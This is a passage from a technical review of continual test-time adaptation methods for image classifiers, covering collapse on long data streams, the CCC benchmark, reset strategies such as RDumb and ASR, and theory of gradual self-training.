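The driving result is a weaker test of the rival methods than it looks. Segformer, the network used, has only one batch-normalisation layer, so recomputing batch statistics was unlikely to help. The result still shows that CoTTA is more stable than Tent. Over the ten rounds, Tent's score on the night images fell from 40.2% to 29.8%, while CoTTA's went from 41.2% to 41.0%. But CoTTA also gained nothing from seeing the same night scenes ten times.

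CoTTA doesn't outperform Tent on every network. In *DPCore*, Zhang, Mehra and colleagues (2024) tested both on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. On ImageNet-C, CoTTA cut the error only from 55.8% to 54.8%, while Tent cut it to 51.0% in less than a third of the time.

### EATA: choosing what to learn from

EATA (Niu et al.) also addresses each failure with a separate component. It updates the same small set of normalisation parameters as Tent, but learns from fewer images and keeps the parameters close to their source values.

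EATA first filters out images with uncertain predictions, because Niu and colleagues had found that adapting on very high-entropy images could lower accuracy. It skips any image whose prediction entropy $E$ exceeds $E_0 = 0.4\ln C$, where $C$ is the number of classes, and weights the rest by $e^{E_0 - E}$. With 1,000 classes, the limit is 2.76 nats, and a completely confident prediction gets about 16 times the weight of one at the limit.

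EATA also skips redundant images. It keeps a running average of the class probabilities it predicted for the images used in earlier updates, and skips a new image if its probabilities are too similar to that average. On the most severe Gaussian noise, the entropy rule cut the number of images used for updates from 50,000 to 26,694 and the error from 71.6% to 65.7%. Skipping redundant images as well reduced the number to 19,121 and the error to 65.0%. Running time fell only slightly, from 113 seconds for Tent to 102 for EATA, because the software still did some of the unneeded computation.

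To limit forgetting, EATA adds a penalty to the entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{o})^2$$

Here $\theta_i^{o}$ is the source value of parameter $i$, and $\omega_i$ measures how much the source model depends on it. To find $\omega_i$, EATA takes about 2,000 unlabelled images from the original conditions, uses the source model's predictions as labels, and averages the squared gradient of the loss with respect to that parameter. This average estimates the parameter's Fisher information. A large value means that a small change in the parameter would noticeably alter predictions on familiar images. If one parameter has 100 times the $\omega$ of another, moving it by 0.1 adds as much to the penalty as moving the other by 1. The penalty therefore allows larger changes to parameters that matter little for the original task, whereas CoTTA restores weights regardless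 of their importance.

EATA computes these importance values once, before adaptation, using a sample from the original conditions. This is a modest exception to the rule that a model adapts using only the test stream. In tests by Niu and colleagues, 300 images were enough.

Without resets, EATA averaged 52.0% error over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, about the same as the 52.2% it averaged when reset before each one. Its accuracy on clean images stayed close to its starting level. Tent's accuracy, also without resets, fell towards zero on both clean and corrupted images after the first three corruptions.

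That is hard to reconcile with the 66.5% error for Tent in the table above, which was also measured on ImageNet-C without resets. Stream length is a likely reason for the difference. Niu and colleagues used all 50,000 images per corruption, while Maharana and colleagues give 5,000 as the usual number in CoTTA's protocol. A ranking from a short stream may not hold on a longer one, and Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark in *RDumb* to test this.

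Training for confidence can move a model's confidence away from its real accuracy. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) introduces EATA-C, a later extension of EATA that adds terms to keep the two closer.

### Fixed blocks and irregular durations

CoTTA and EATA both pull the adapted model back towards the source model. Neither stores what it learned under one condition, such as fog, for when that condition returns. Whether that matters depends on the schedule, meaning the order in which domains arrive and how long each one lasts.

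In the corruption sequences, each domain lasts for the same number of images, changes abruptly to the next, and never returns within a single pass. Zhang and colleagues count 11,730 batches of 64 images in the full ImageNet-C sequence and only 14 boundaries between corruptions. A method has 782 batches to adapt to each corruption, so a slow start hardly affects its average performance.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a less orderly schedule, continual dynamic change, in which domains return at unpredictable times and stay for varying lengths. A car on a mountain road, for example, might pass through sunshine, a tunnel, valley fog and sunshine again. They generate the schedule with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random proportions. Domains come in long blocks when its parameter $\delta$ is small and switch rapidly when it is large. The table compares errors on ImageNet-C at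 $\delta = 1$. RoTTA is designed for streams whose neighbouring images share a class, and ViDA adds small modules that first need training on source data.

| Method, on a vision transformer | Error with fixed blocks (%) | Error with irregular durations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Tent | 51.0 | 57.1 |
| RoTTA | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| ViDA | 43.4 | 52.1 |
| DPCore | 39.9 | 42.1 |

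The images are the same in both columns, so the schedule alone removes most of ViDA's gain and makes Tent worse than no adaptation. Zhang and colleagues see three causes. A method with many parameters may not learn anything useful during a short time in one domain. Frequent changes also overwrite earlier learning more often, which worsens forgetting. The third cause is negative transfer, in which adapting to one domain harms performance in the next.

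Experiments with prompts, the small add-ons that DPCore trains, showed that a prompt learned on one corruption can increase error on another, which is called negative transfer. A prompt learned on Gaussian noise worked almost as well on shot noise, a similar corruption, as one learned on shot noise itself (40.4% error against 39.9%). On low-contrast images, the same prompt raised the error from 91.4% to 95.7%, whereas a prompt learned on those images lowered it to 42.9%.

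### DPCore: a store of small adaptations

DPCore leaves the network's weights alone. A prompt consists of eight extra tokens inserted among the image patches, 6,144 numbers in all, and DPCore trains these so that the batch's features look like source features. It measures the mismatch as

$$d = \|\mu_S - \mu_t\| + \|\sigma_S - \sigma_t\|$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the network's features, $S$ marks the source and $t$ the current batch. The source values come from 300 unlabelled training images. Because DPCore uses neither pseudo-labels nor entropy, a wrong class prediction cannot feed back into its updates.

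DPCore stores each prompt with the feature statistics of the batches that produced it. When a new batch arrives, DPCore compares the batch's statistics with the stored ones and blends the stored prompts, giving more weight to closer matches. If the blend reduces $d$ by at least a fifth, the batch probably resembles earlier ones, so DPCore refines the blend with one training step and updates the stored prompts. Otherwise, it learns a new prompt in 50 steps and adds it to the store.

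DPCore's set of prompts helps when conditions last only briefly, because several short spells of fog can train the same prompt. It also limits negative transfer, since an unfamiliar batch gets its own prompt. DPCore ended with 14 prompts under fixed blocks and 25 under irregular durations. Its error was 39.9%, compared with 41.2% for a version that knew the domain boundaries and learned one prompt per corruption, apparently because similar corruptions could share prompts. With a single prompt for everything, the error was 50.8%. With a new prompt for every batch, it was 48.3%, and the method took more than ten times as long as Tent.

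DPCore's margin over other methods depends on the test. When Zhang and colleagues generated irregular streams in a second way, DPCore had 43.2% error and SAR, an entropy method with added safeguards, had 47.4%. This gap is much smaller than the ten points between ViDA and DPCore in the table. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simplified DPCore sorts batches correctly whatever order they arrive in, but the proof assumes that the domains form well-separated clusters.

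DPCore's main weakness is that it assumes every batch comes from one domain. When images arrived one at a time, Zhang and colleagues collected 64 before each update. This worked when domains came in fixed blocks, with 41.2% error, but they found it ineffective when domains changed often, because the collected images then came from several domains. DPCore's error also rose, to 43.9%, on a fixed-block stream in which neighbouring images tended to share a class.

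### Recurring domains

When conditions return, a model can reuse an earlier adaptation. Cityscapes-to-ACDC is a small test of this. Over three rounds in fixed order, DPCore's score rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. With irregular durations it fell from 61.4% to 60.7%, so storing prompts doesn't guarantee improvement with repetition. CoTTA fell from 58.0% to 56.5% on the irregular version, ending the third round just below the frozen model's 56.7%.

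*ReservoirTTA*, by Vray, Tomar and colleagues (2025), focuses on domains that recur. Its test protocols include domains that return in a fixed order, domains that return unpredictably, and conditions that change smoothly. The method, an add-on for existing adaptation methods, maintains a reservoir of separately adapted models. It groups incoming images by visual style and sends each group to the model that specialises in it. A model adapted to fog can therefore stay unchanged while night images arrive and be used again when fog returns. Unlike DPCore, which stores small prompts for one frozen network, ReservoirTTA stores different versions of the adapted parameters.

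*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports results for ReservoirTTA over 20 visits to the same sequence of domains. Accuracy was 31.5% on the first visit, 36.6% on the second and 37.1% on the twentieth. Nearly all the improvement came by the second visit and it lasted, which is consistent with reuse, but the underlying adaptation method also contributes to these figures. Methods without a reservoir can benefit from repetition too. In the same paper, RMT, a teacher-student method that can also draw on source data, rose from 27.6% to 42.1% over 20 visits. RoTTA rose from 12.5% to 21.9% by the seventh visit, then fell to 13.0%.

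Recurrence is also a useful diagnostic. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) returns a model to the same environments repeatedly, so that a falling score can't be attributed to harder images.

### Beyond images

Much less evidence exists outside vision. Maharana and colleagues cite a 2025 study of continual adaptation for text understanding, but note that language research has no standard counterpart to ImageNet-C, which makes progress hard to measure. A change of domain can alter a text's meaning as well as its surface form, whereas a blurred photo of a cat still shows a cat.

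The closest result they describe for large language models is TTRL, a 2025 method that adapts a model to unlabelled questions. The model answers each question several times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority. The majority answer acts as a pseudo-label, so training also rewards a mistake when most of the answers share it. TTRL brought strong gains in mathematical reasoning, but its tests used one fixed kind of task at a time, so they do not show how the model would perform if the questions moved from mathematics to programming and back.

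## Collapse on long streams

The test streams in the last section were short compared with those a deployed system processes. The usual ImageNet-C sequence has 75,000 images, and a camera taking one frame a second exceeds that within a day. Over millions of images, most adaptation methods end up less accurate than the frozen source model. Researchers call this collapse, but they use the word in two senses.

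Press and colleagues call a model collapsed once its accuracy has fallen below that of the source model. Hoang and colleagues say a model collapses when the probability that it predicts any of a set of classes goes to zero, even though those classes still occur in the stream. In the extreme case, the model gives every picture the same label.

The two kinds of collapse usually occur together, because a model that never predicts a class is wrong about every picture of it. But either can happen alone. Recomputing normalisation statistics made a ResNet-50 less accurate on ImageNet-v2, which is collapse in the first sense, although the model may not have lost any classes. Conversely, suppose a stream is so corrupted that the source model gets only 1.5% of pictures right. A model that has lost 900 of 1,000 equally common classes, but recognises half the pictures from the other 100, is 5% accurate,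 so it has collapsed only in the second sense. Below, "collapse" means accuracy below the source model's unless the text mentions lost classes.

### How a model loses a class

Hoang and colleagues study how a very simple classifier loses a class. The inputs are single numbers drawn from two bell curves, with class 0 centred at $\mu_0$ and class 1 at $\mu_1$. The classifier keeps an estimate of each centre, assigns each input to the more likely class, and moves that class's estimated centre slightly towards the newly labelled inputs.

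Let $\epsilon$ be the share of inputs labelled 0 that really belong to class 1. The average input labelled 0 then lies a fraction $\epsilon$ of the way from $\mu_0$ to $\mu_1$, and the estimated centre moves towards that point. If the true centres are 0 and 10 and $\epsilon$ stays at 10%, the estimate for class 0 drifts from 0 to 1 and stops. It moves further only if the error rate rises. In general, with $d$ the current distance from the estimate to $\mu_1$, the drift continues as long as

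$$\epsilon > 1 - \frac{d}{|\mu_0-\mu_1|}$$

Collapse therefore requires an error rate that keeps growing. It is complete when $\epsilon$ equals the true share of class 1, because the classifier then labels every input 0. With equally common classes, the estimate for class 0 ends up at 5, with a spread wide enough to cover both curves. No input is labelled 1 any more, so nothing can correct the estimate for class 1. Hoang and colleagues conclude that only a reset to the source parameters can bring back a lost class.

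They produced the errors by flipping labels, so the analysis shows the effect of a rising error rate but not its cause. In a real classifier, the drift itself is a plausible cause, since a classifier whose centre for one class has moved towards the other class will assign more of the other class's members to that centre.

Real models often improve before they collapse. Press and colleagues reproduced this with Tent on two clouds of points in a plane. Their corruption rotates the clouds slightly and adds noise, mostly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes. Tent finds a good setting and stays there when the noise is moderate, but when the noise is much stronger it moves past that setting, because stretching the noise direction makes predictions still more confident. The size of the weights is not a useful warning sign, because in a real network on a long stream their growth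 became visible only after accuracy had collapsed.

### The CCC benchmark

Before 2023, the standard long test joined the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions into one sequence of 750,000 images. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so accuracy could fall either because the model was failing or because the corruption was harder. Press and colleagues built a longer test of more even difficulty, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC).

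1. They apply two corruptions to each image, each with a severity from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25.
2. To learn how hard each combination is, they ran a frozen ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet pictures under every one. There are 210 ordered pairs of corruptions and 441 pairs of severities, so this took about 463 million images.
3. A run begins with one corruption alone, at a severity that gives roughly the chosen accuracy. Each step either weakens the first corruption or strengthens the second by 0.25, along a path that keeps the frozen model's accuracy near the target. Once the first has gone, a third begins to replace the second.
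4. At each step the model receives 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 randomly cropped and flipped pictures, depending on the chosen speed.

The target accuracy is 34% on CCC-Easy, 17% on CCC-Medium and 2% on CCC-Hard. Each level has nine runs, one for each combination of three speeds and three corruption orders. Each run has 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 batches of 64. Because the frozen model's accuracy stays nearly constant, a lasting decline in an adapted model's accuracy must come from the adaptation.

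### Resetting every 1,000 steps

Press and colleagues also proposed RDumb, a deliberately simple method that runs ETA (EATA without the anti-forgetting penalty) and restores the source model every 1,000 steps. The table gives their accuracies with a ResNet-50.

| Method | Joined ImageNet-C (%) | CCC-Easy (%) | CCC-Medium (%) | CCC-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
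| Recomputed statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

The study overturned conclusions drawn from shorter streams. CoTTA beats the frozen model on the joined sequence but has less than half the frozen model's accuracy on CCC-Easy. ETA looks like one of the best methods on the joined sequence but gets almost nothing right on CCC-Medium. Of the earlier methods that learn from the stream, only EATA stays above the frozen model at every level, and RDumb beats EATA each time.

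Resets work because ETA learns quickly. On four corruptions set aside for tuning, its accuracy peaked after about 200 steps and then fell more slowly than it had risen. The reset interval mattered little within a certain range. Accuracy was 46.7% with a reset every 1,000 steps and 46.4% with one every 2,000, but only 42.1% with one every 125.

Part of these gains comes from recomputing statistics on each batch. That method carries nothing over between batches, so it cannot accumulate errors. In the table, it accounts for 8.5 of the 15.2 points that RDumb gains over the frozen model on CCC-Easy.

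### Why an averaged teacher only delays collapse

The slow averaging in CoTTA's teacher smooths out the noise in individual student updates, but it also absorbs any lasting error. With $\theta'_n$ for the teacher after $n$ batches, $\theta_i$ for the student after batch $i$ and $\theta_0$ for the source model, repeated use of the averaging rule gives

$$\theta'_n = \alpha^n\theta_0 + (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha^{n-i}\theta_i$$

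After $n$ batches, the source model's direct share of the teacher's weights is $\alpha^n$. At the usual $\alpha = 0.999$, this is 37% after 1,000 batches and 0.7% after 5,000, which is less than a twentieth of the way through a CCC run. From then on, the teacher is almost entirely an average of students trained on the teacher's own earlier labels. CoTTA's random restoration puts some source weights back into the student, but in the table above this was not enough to prevent collapse.

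A slower average postpones the problem. At $\alpha = 0.9999$, the source share is still 61% after 5,000 batches and takes about 46,000 to fall below 1%. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) reports results for CoTTA with this setting on repeated passes through CIFAR-10-C. Its accuracy averaged 78.3% over 20 passes, compared with 68.4% for a version whose teacher never changed, but by 100 passes it had fallen below that version.

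They also tested the teacher without CoTTA's other safeguards, on one CCC-Medium run of 7.5 million images where the frozen source model scores 16.8%. A student trained with CoTTA's consistency loss reached 1.6% accuracy with the averaged teacher and 27.2% with a teacher fixed at the source weights. A second loss, which pulls together the features of two altered versions of the same image, gave 5.8% with the averaged teacher and 31.8% with the fixed one.

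A fixed teacher still makes mistakes, but they don't depend on what the student has learned. This breaks the loop in which a worse student produces a worse teacher. The test is strong evidence that the loop causes the collapse. It is much weaker evidence that the student learned anything from the fixed teacher, because recomputing the statistics alone gives 27.3% on the same run. With the consistency loss, freezing the teacher prevented the damage but added nothing. Only the second loss produced a real gain, of about 4.5 points.

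Freezing the teacher can also lower accuracy when the averaged teacher is doing well. Over 20 passes through ImageNet-C, the full CoTTA method averaged 52.8% accuracy with its usual teacher and 35.4% with a fixed one. Letting the teacher learn for one pass and then freezing it gave 45.0%. On DomainNet-126, the same schedule lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 49.1%. Users must also decide when to freeze the teacher, with no labels to guide the choice.

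Whether a model collapses depends on more than the length of the stream. Press and colleagues ran Tent on 100 million CIFAR-10-C images without a collapse, whereas Sójka and colleagues measured 20.1% accuracy over 3 million, against 56.5% for the frozen model. Different learning rates may explain the contradiction. When Sójka and colleagues multiplied CoTTA's learning rate by ten, its accuracy on repeated ImageNet-C fell from 52.8% to 4.1%.

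### PeTTA: slowing the teacher as it drifts

Hoang and colleagues keep the averaged teacher in their method, PeTTA, but watch how far it has moved. For each class, PeTTA tracks the average features of the pictures to which it gives that label, and compares them with the class's average features in the source model. If $D$ is the distance between the two, scaled by the spread of the source features, the drift score is

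$$\gamma = 1 - e^{-D^2}$$

The score is about 0.1 when $D^2 = 0.1$ and 0.63 when $D^2 = 1$. As the score rises, PeTTA pulls the student harder towards the source parameters and updates the teacher more slowly. Computing the source averages requires a small sample of unlabelled source images.

In Hoang and colleagues' test of 20 passes through CIFAR-10-C, PeTTA's error stayed level while that of RoTTA, another averaged-teacher method, climbed above the frozen model's. Later tests suggest that PeTTA is stable partly because it adapts little. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* reports PeTTA accuracies of 36.9%, 22.6% and 6.0% on the three CCC levels. These are all higher than the frozen model's but lower than those Press and colleagues measured for recomputed statistics alone. Sójka and colleagues measured 13.4% for PeTTA in their CCC-Medium run, which is lower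 than the frozen model's accuracy.

### ROID: pulling the weights back at every step

Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023), in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, identified a cause of decline besides wrong pseudo-labels. They adapted a ResNet-50 with Tent to 40,000 images of one corruption, then tested it on held-out images of all 15. A higher learning rate improved results on that corruption and similar ones but did more harm on the others. The same happened when they trained with correct labels. Training on any narrow set of images can reduce a model's general ability, so even perfect pseudo-labels would not fully prevent the decline.

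Their method, ROID, follows every update with what they call weight ensembling:

$$\theta \leftarrow m\,\theta + (1-m)\,\theta_0$$

Here $m$ is slightly below 1. The rule resembles the teacher's averaging rule, but it mixes in the source model at every step, so the source's influence never fades. Each application multiplies the model's displacement from the source by $m$. At $m = 0.99$, a model whose updates all had the same length and direction would stop about 99 update lengths from the source. ROID adapts only the normalisation parameters, so the stored copy of $\theta_0$ takes little memory.

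The method also gives more weight to images whose predictions are confident and differ from the recent average. This helps keep a few classes from gradually dominating the predictions.

A later method, CMF, extends ROID by letting the stored source copy follow the adapted model, and its results show why the reference point should stay fixed. In the 2026 reset paper's ResNet-50 tests, the two methods scored within a point of each other on CCC-Easy and CCC-Medium, but on CCC-Hard ROID reached 12.5% and CMF 0.9%.

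### Adaptive and selective resets

RDumb resets on a fixed schedule, whether or not the model is collapsing. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, published in March 2026, introduces adaptive and selective reset (ASR), an add-on that uses the model's predictions to determine when to reset and how much of the network to restore.

**The trigger.** ASR averages the network's raw class scores over a batch and turns the result into probabilities $\hat p_c$. It then computes the concentration

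$$C = \sum_c \hat p_c \log \hat p_c$$

which is the entropy with its sign reversed. With 1,000 classes, $C$ is $-6.9$ when the probabilities are equal and 0 when one class has everything. ASR resets when $C$ rises above its own running average. After each reset, the average restarts at $-6.2$, the value for an even spread over 500 classes, to leave the model time to adapt. In a stream with permanently unequal classes, the average rises too, which reduces the number of false alarms.

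Earlier work found that wrong training labels first damage the layers near a network's output. ASR therefore resets at least the last half of the network's layers, and more if $C$ is far above the average. With the ResNet-50 settings, it resets the last 70% of the layers when $C$ exceeds the average by 0.01, and all of them when the excess is 0.025.

To recover knowledge lost in resets, ASR keeps an average of the adapted parameters and of their Fisher information between resets. Fisher information measures each parameter's importance, as in EATA. A penalty then pulls important parameters towards their averaged values, which reflect what the model learned in earlier conditions, rather than towards the source model as EATA does. The penalty is stronger when the adapted and source models disagree about more of the batch. Parameters from just before a reset are the most likely to be damaged,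 so the average gives every step since the previous reset equal weight instead of favouring recent ones.

The table shows the effect on three methods with a ResNet-50 on CCC-Hard, where the frozen model scores 1.3%.

| Method | No resets (%) | Reset every 1,000 steps (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 0.3 | 9.8 | 17.1 |
| EATA | 0.8 | 11.1 | 16.2 |
| ROID | 12.5 | 15.4 | 22.2 |

Gains were smaller on the easier levels. Periodic resets slightly lowered ROID's accuracy, from 49.9% to 49.7% on CCC-Easy and from 40.5% to 40.1% on CCC-Medium, while ASR raised it to 51.4% and 42.8%. ROID with ASR took 0.20 seconds per batch, compared with 0.125 for ROID alone.

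The choice of when and where to reset matters more than the recovery penalty. On a single CCC-Hard run, the full method scored 21.4%. Resetting every 20,000 steps instead of using the trigger gave 17.2%, resetting all layers gave 16.0%, and removing the Fisher weights gave 20.2%. Always resetting the last half of the layers gave 20.8%, so adjusting that share adds little.

ASR's trigger is more sensitive to design details than these results suggest. Accuracy on CCC-Hard falls to 0.7% if ASR converts scores to probabilities before averaging them over the batch instead of afterwards, and to 0.3% with one alternative rule for how fast the running average moves. The researchers chose ASR's settings on 5% of one CCC-Hard run and used them on every benchmark. The settings transferred well, but the largest gains are on the kind of stream used to choose them.

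### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no batch-normalisation layers, so it cannot get the safe accuracy gain that a ResNet gets from recomputed statistics. Press and colleagues found that EATA, which had not collapsed in their ResNet tests, reached 38.5% accuracy on CCC-Medium with a transformer, compared with 42.0% for the frozen model and 50.2% for RDumb. Doubling the strength of EATA's penalty lowered its accuracy to 16.5%.

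The 2026 reset paper tested newer methods, including REM and C-MAE, on the same kind of network. REM is an entropy method. C-MAE builds on masked autoencoders, which are networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of an image.

| Method, on a vision transformer | CCC-Easy (%) | CCC-Medium (%) | CCC-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen source model | 54.9 | 41.7 | 14.8 |
| ETA | 45.1 | 33.7 | 1.2 |
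| CMF | 61.5 | 51.5 | 1.8 |
| REM | 66.2 | 58.0 | 11.0 |
| C-MAE | 51.2 | 43.5 | 26.9 |
| ROID | 60.9 | 52.2 | 14.3 |
| ROID, reset every 1,000 steps | 60.6 | 51.7 | 25.7 |
| ROID with ASR | 61.5 | 53.6 | 28.1 |

Four of the methods without resets average below the frozen model on CCC-Hard, including REM, which is the best in the table on the other two levels. Results also varied widely between runs, although only the order and speed of the corruptions changed. Over the nine CCC-Hard runs, REM ranged from 3.8% to 38.5% and ROID from 1.0% to 25.8%, so testing either method on a single stream could easily be misleading.

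Resets do not always prevent collapse. On ViT-Tiny, a much smaller transformer, ROID's accuracy on CCC-Hard was 0.1% with no resets, with periodic resets and with ASR, which is what random guessing would give with 1,000 classes. The paper attributes this to the network's limited capacity, but that can't be the whole reason, because ETA with ASR reached 5.3% on the same network.

### Two scores for EATA

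With a ResNet-50 on CCC-Hard, the hardest stream, EATA avoided collapse in the 2023 study, scoring 8.7%, but collapsed to 0.8% in the 2026 study. The 2026 paper does not explain the difference.

Part of the answer is probably how EATA's importance values are calculated. The original code computes them from clean ImageNet images. Press and colleagues regarded this as improper access to source data and used the first 2,000 images of the stream instead. The 2026 paper ran every method in the code library from Marsden and colleagues, who describe EATA as needing source data, so it probably used clean images. The source model is confident on clean images, so the gradients are small. This makes the importance values small too, which weakens the penalty at the same nominal strength.

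Press and colleagues' own tests fit this account. When they cut the penalty's strength from 2,000 to 100, accuracy rose from 35.4% to 36.5% on CCC-Medium and fell from 8.7% to 3.8% on CCC-Hard. The 2026 scores are likewise higher than the 2023 scores on CCC-Medium, at 39.2%, and lower on CCC-Hard, at 0.8%.

But something else must differ, because ETA has no penalty or importance values, yet its score on CCC-Medium was 1.1% in 2023 and 19.0% in 2026. RDumb, which is ETA with resets, scored nearly the same on CCC-Hard in both papers, 9.6% and 9.8%. The two implementations therefore seem to behave similarly over 1,000 steps and diverge over 100,000, which would be expected if small differences in the updates accumulate.

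### What a reset throws away

Resets discard useful learning along with the errors. Sójka and colleagues criticize RDumb for this, citing the sharp drops in accuracy after each reset and the need to choose an interval. The 2026 reset paper measured the drops on CCC-Hard by comparing accuracy in the ten batches before each reset with accuracy in the ten after it. About 60% of RDumb's resets raised accuracy immediately, by 4.3 points on average. The other 40% lowered it by 11.6 points on average, and the model took 214 batches to recover, about a fifth of the time until the next reset. Across all resets, accuracy immediately fell by about two points on average. RDumb still beats ETA by a wide margin on that stream because ETA without resets ends up with near-zero accuracy.

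Harmful resets made up 38% of ASR's total, but they were less damaging, with an average loss of 2.5 points and a recovery time of 32 batches.

Streams that return to earlier conditions measure the value of the discarded learning more directly. In one test, a ResNet-50 went through the same four severe ImageNet-C corruptions 20 times. Without resets, ROID's accuracy rose from 35.3% on the first visit to 38.0% on the last. With periodic resets it rose only from 35.6% to 35.8%, so it kept almost nothing it had learned. With ASR it rose from 35.7% to 43.0%. The objection is therefore right about full, periodic resets on this stream. But ROID without resets ended five points below ASR, so keeping everything was not the best choice either.

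The benefit of preserving what a model has learned depends on the stream. On clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches, also repeated 20 times, ROID ended at 46.2% accuracy alone, 45.6% with periodic resets and 46.3% with ASR. Preserving learning can also do harm if ASR resets too late. When the researchers delayed its resets until the concentration exceeded its running average by 0.01, ETA's average accuracy over the 20 visits to the ImageNet-C corruptions fell from 36.9% to 28.3%, below the 35.9% it achieved with no resets. By then, the recovery penalty was pulling the model back towards parameters that were already damaged.

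## Gradual transitions between conditions

The methods described so far treat each new condition as a separate problem, but some conditions change gradually, as when dusk turns into night or a sensor ages over years. A model may be able to adapt to each stage of such a change even if it could not adapt directly to the final condition.

A shift is gradual if the distance between successive distributions stays below a small bound $\epsilon$:

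$$\rho(P_t, P_{t+1}) < \epsilon \quad \text{for } t = 0, 1, \dots, T-1$$

$P_0$ is the source domain, $P_T$ is the target, and the others are intermediate domains. The distance from $P_0$ to $P_T$ can still be large. In the usual ImageNet-C sequence, each change replaces one severe corruption with another, so even a long sequence is not gradual.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) gave the first theoretical analysis of this setting in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*. They measure the distance between successive distributions by pairing the points of one with those of the next so that the longest move is as short as possible. The length of that move is the Wasserstein-infinity distance. They compute it separately for each of the two classes and take the larger value, so a small value means that no example of either class moves far in a single step.

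### Gradual self-training

Gradual self-training uses pseudo-labels to carry a classifier from source to target. The current model labels the first intermediate dataset, a new model trains on those labels, and the new model labels the next dataset. This continues until the target:

$$\theta_t = \mathrm{ST}(\theta_{t-1}, S_t)$$

$S_t$ is the unlabelled dataset from domain $t$, and ST stands for one round of labelling and retraining.

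Suppose two classes form tight clusters at −1 and +1 on a line, with a threshold at 0, and both move right by 1.5. If they move in one jump, they land at 0.5 and 2.5, both above the threshold, so the model gives every example the upper label. Retraining on those labels cannot help, because they no longer distinguish the clusters. The table shows the same shift in five steps of 0.3, with the threshold moving to the midpoint between the clusters after each step.

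| Step | Lower cluster | Upper cluster | Threshold when labelling | Threshold after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Every label stays correct. Each cluster starts each step at a distance of 1 from the threshold, so any step shorter than 1 would work, and two steps of 0.75 would have been enough.

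In real clusters, some examples lie far from the center. If each class is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2% of examples are on the wrong side of the threshold at the start and about 4% after the first step, so the next model learns from some wrong labels.

### Regularisation and hard labels

In the example, refitting has to move the threshold. After the first step, the old threshold at 0 still separates the clusters perfectly, so a training procedure that only minimizes the number of mistakes could leave it there. By the fourth step, the lower cluster would have crossed 0.

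Regularisation prevents this by limiting the size of the model's weights. Without that limit, training can reduce the loss by scaling up all the weights, which raises the model's confidence without changing any predicted label. The limit forces training to place the threshold well away from both classes, and this margin keeps most labels correct after the next small shift. Regularisation matters less in ordinary supervised learning as data become plentiful, but gradual self-training requires it even with unlimited data.

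Hard labels matter for a similar reason. A model already matches its own soft labels exactly, so training on them starts at minimum loss and need not change the model.

The proof also requires a capped loss, such as the ramp loss $\min(\max(1-m,0),1)$, where the score $m$ is positive when the model agrees with the label and grows with confidence. The cap means that one wrongly labelled point far from the threshold can add at most 1. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the uncapped version, the hinge loss, gives a classifier that is wrong on every example after two steps. In practice the hinge loss tends to work better because it is easier to optimise.

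### A bound that multiplies errors

Kumar and colleagues make four assumptions about the data:

- In every domain, some linear classifier with weights of length at most $R$ has a ramp loss no greater than a small value $\alpha^*$. Its margin is $1/R$.
- No class moves as far as $1/R$ between successive domains.
- The class proportions stay constant.
- The inputs have a bounded average size, $B$.

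The best classifier may differ from one domain to the next, so these assumptions allow $p(y\mid x)$ to change. After a step of size $\rho$, with $n$ unlabelled examples, the new loss satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L_{\text{new}} \le \frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L_{\text{old}} + \alpha^* + \frac{4BR+\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}$$

As with the moving clusters, the old model labels most examples correctly because the shift is smaller than the margin. A good classifier exists for the new domain, so training on these mostly correct labels produces one that is nearly as good.

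Over $T$ steps, the bound multiplies the starting loss by $\beta^{T+1}$, where $\beta = 2/(1-\rho R)$. With $R=1$ and $\rho=0.3$, as in the example, $\beta$ is about 2.9 and the factor after five steps is about 540. With unlimited data, a starting loss of zero stays at zero, but a starting loss of 0.1% gives a bound of 54%. Some of this growth is unavoidable, since Kumar and colleagues construct a sequence of small shifts in which the loss at least doubles every two steps, up to one half.

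The bound is still better than any guarantee for direct adaptation. In another construction, a classifier with zero loss on the source reaches the maximum loss after two small shifts, and self-training directly on the target does not fix this. But a single round of self-training on unshifted data can double the loss, while a frozen model's loss would stay the same.

Under stronger assumptions, errors do not accumulate. Kumar and colleagues consider two classes that follow spherical Gaussian distributions with equal variance, whose centres stay well apart and move slowly. Given unlimited unlabelled data, a nearly optimal source classifier then leads to the best possible target classifier. The proof assumes that each update finds the best classifier near the previous one, which real training may not do.

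### Rotating digits and yearbook portraits

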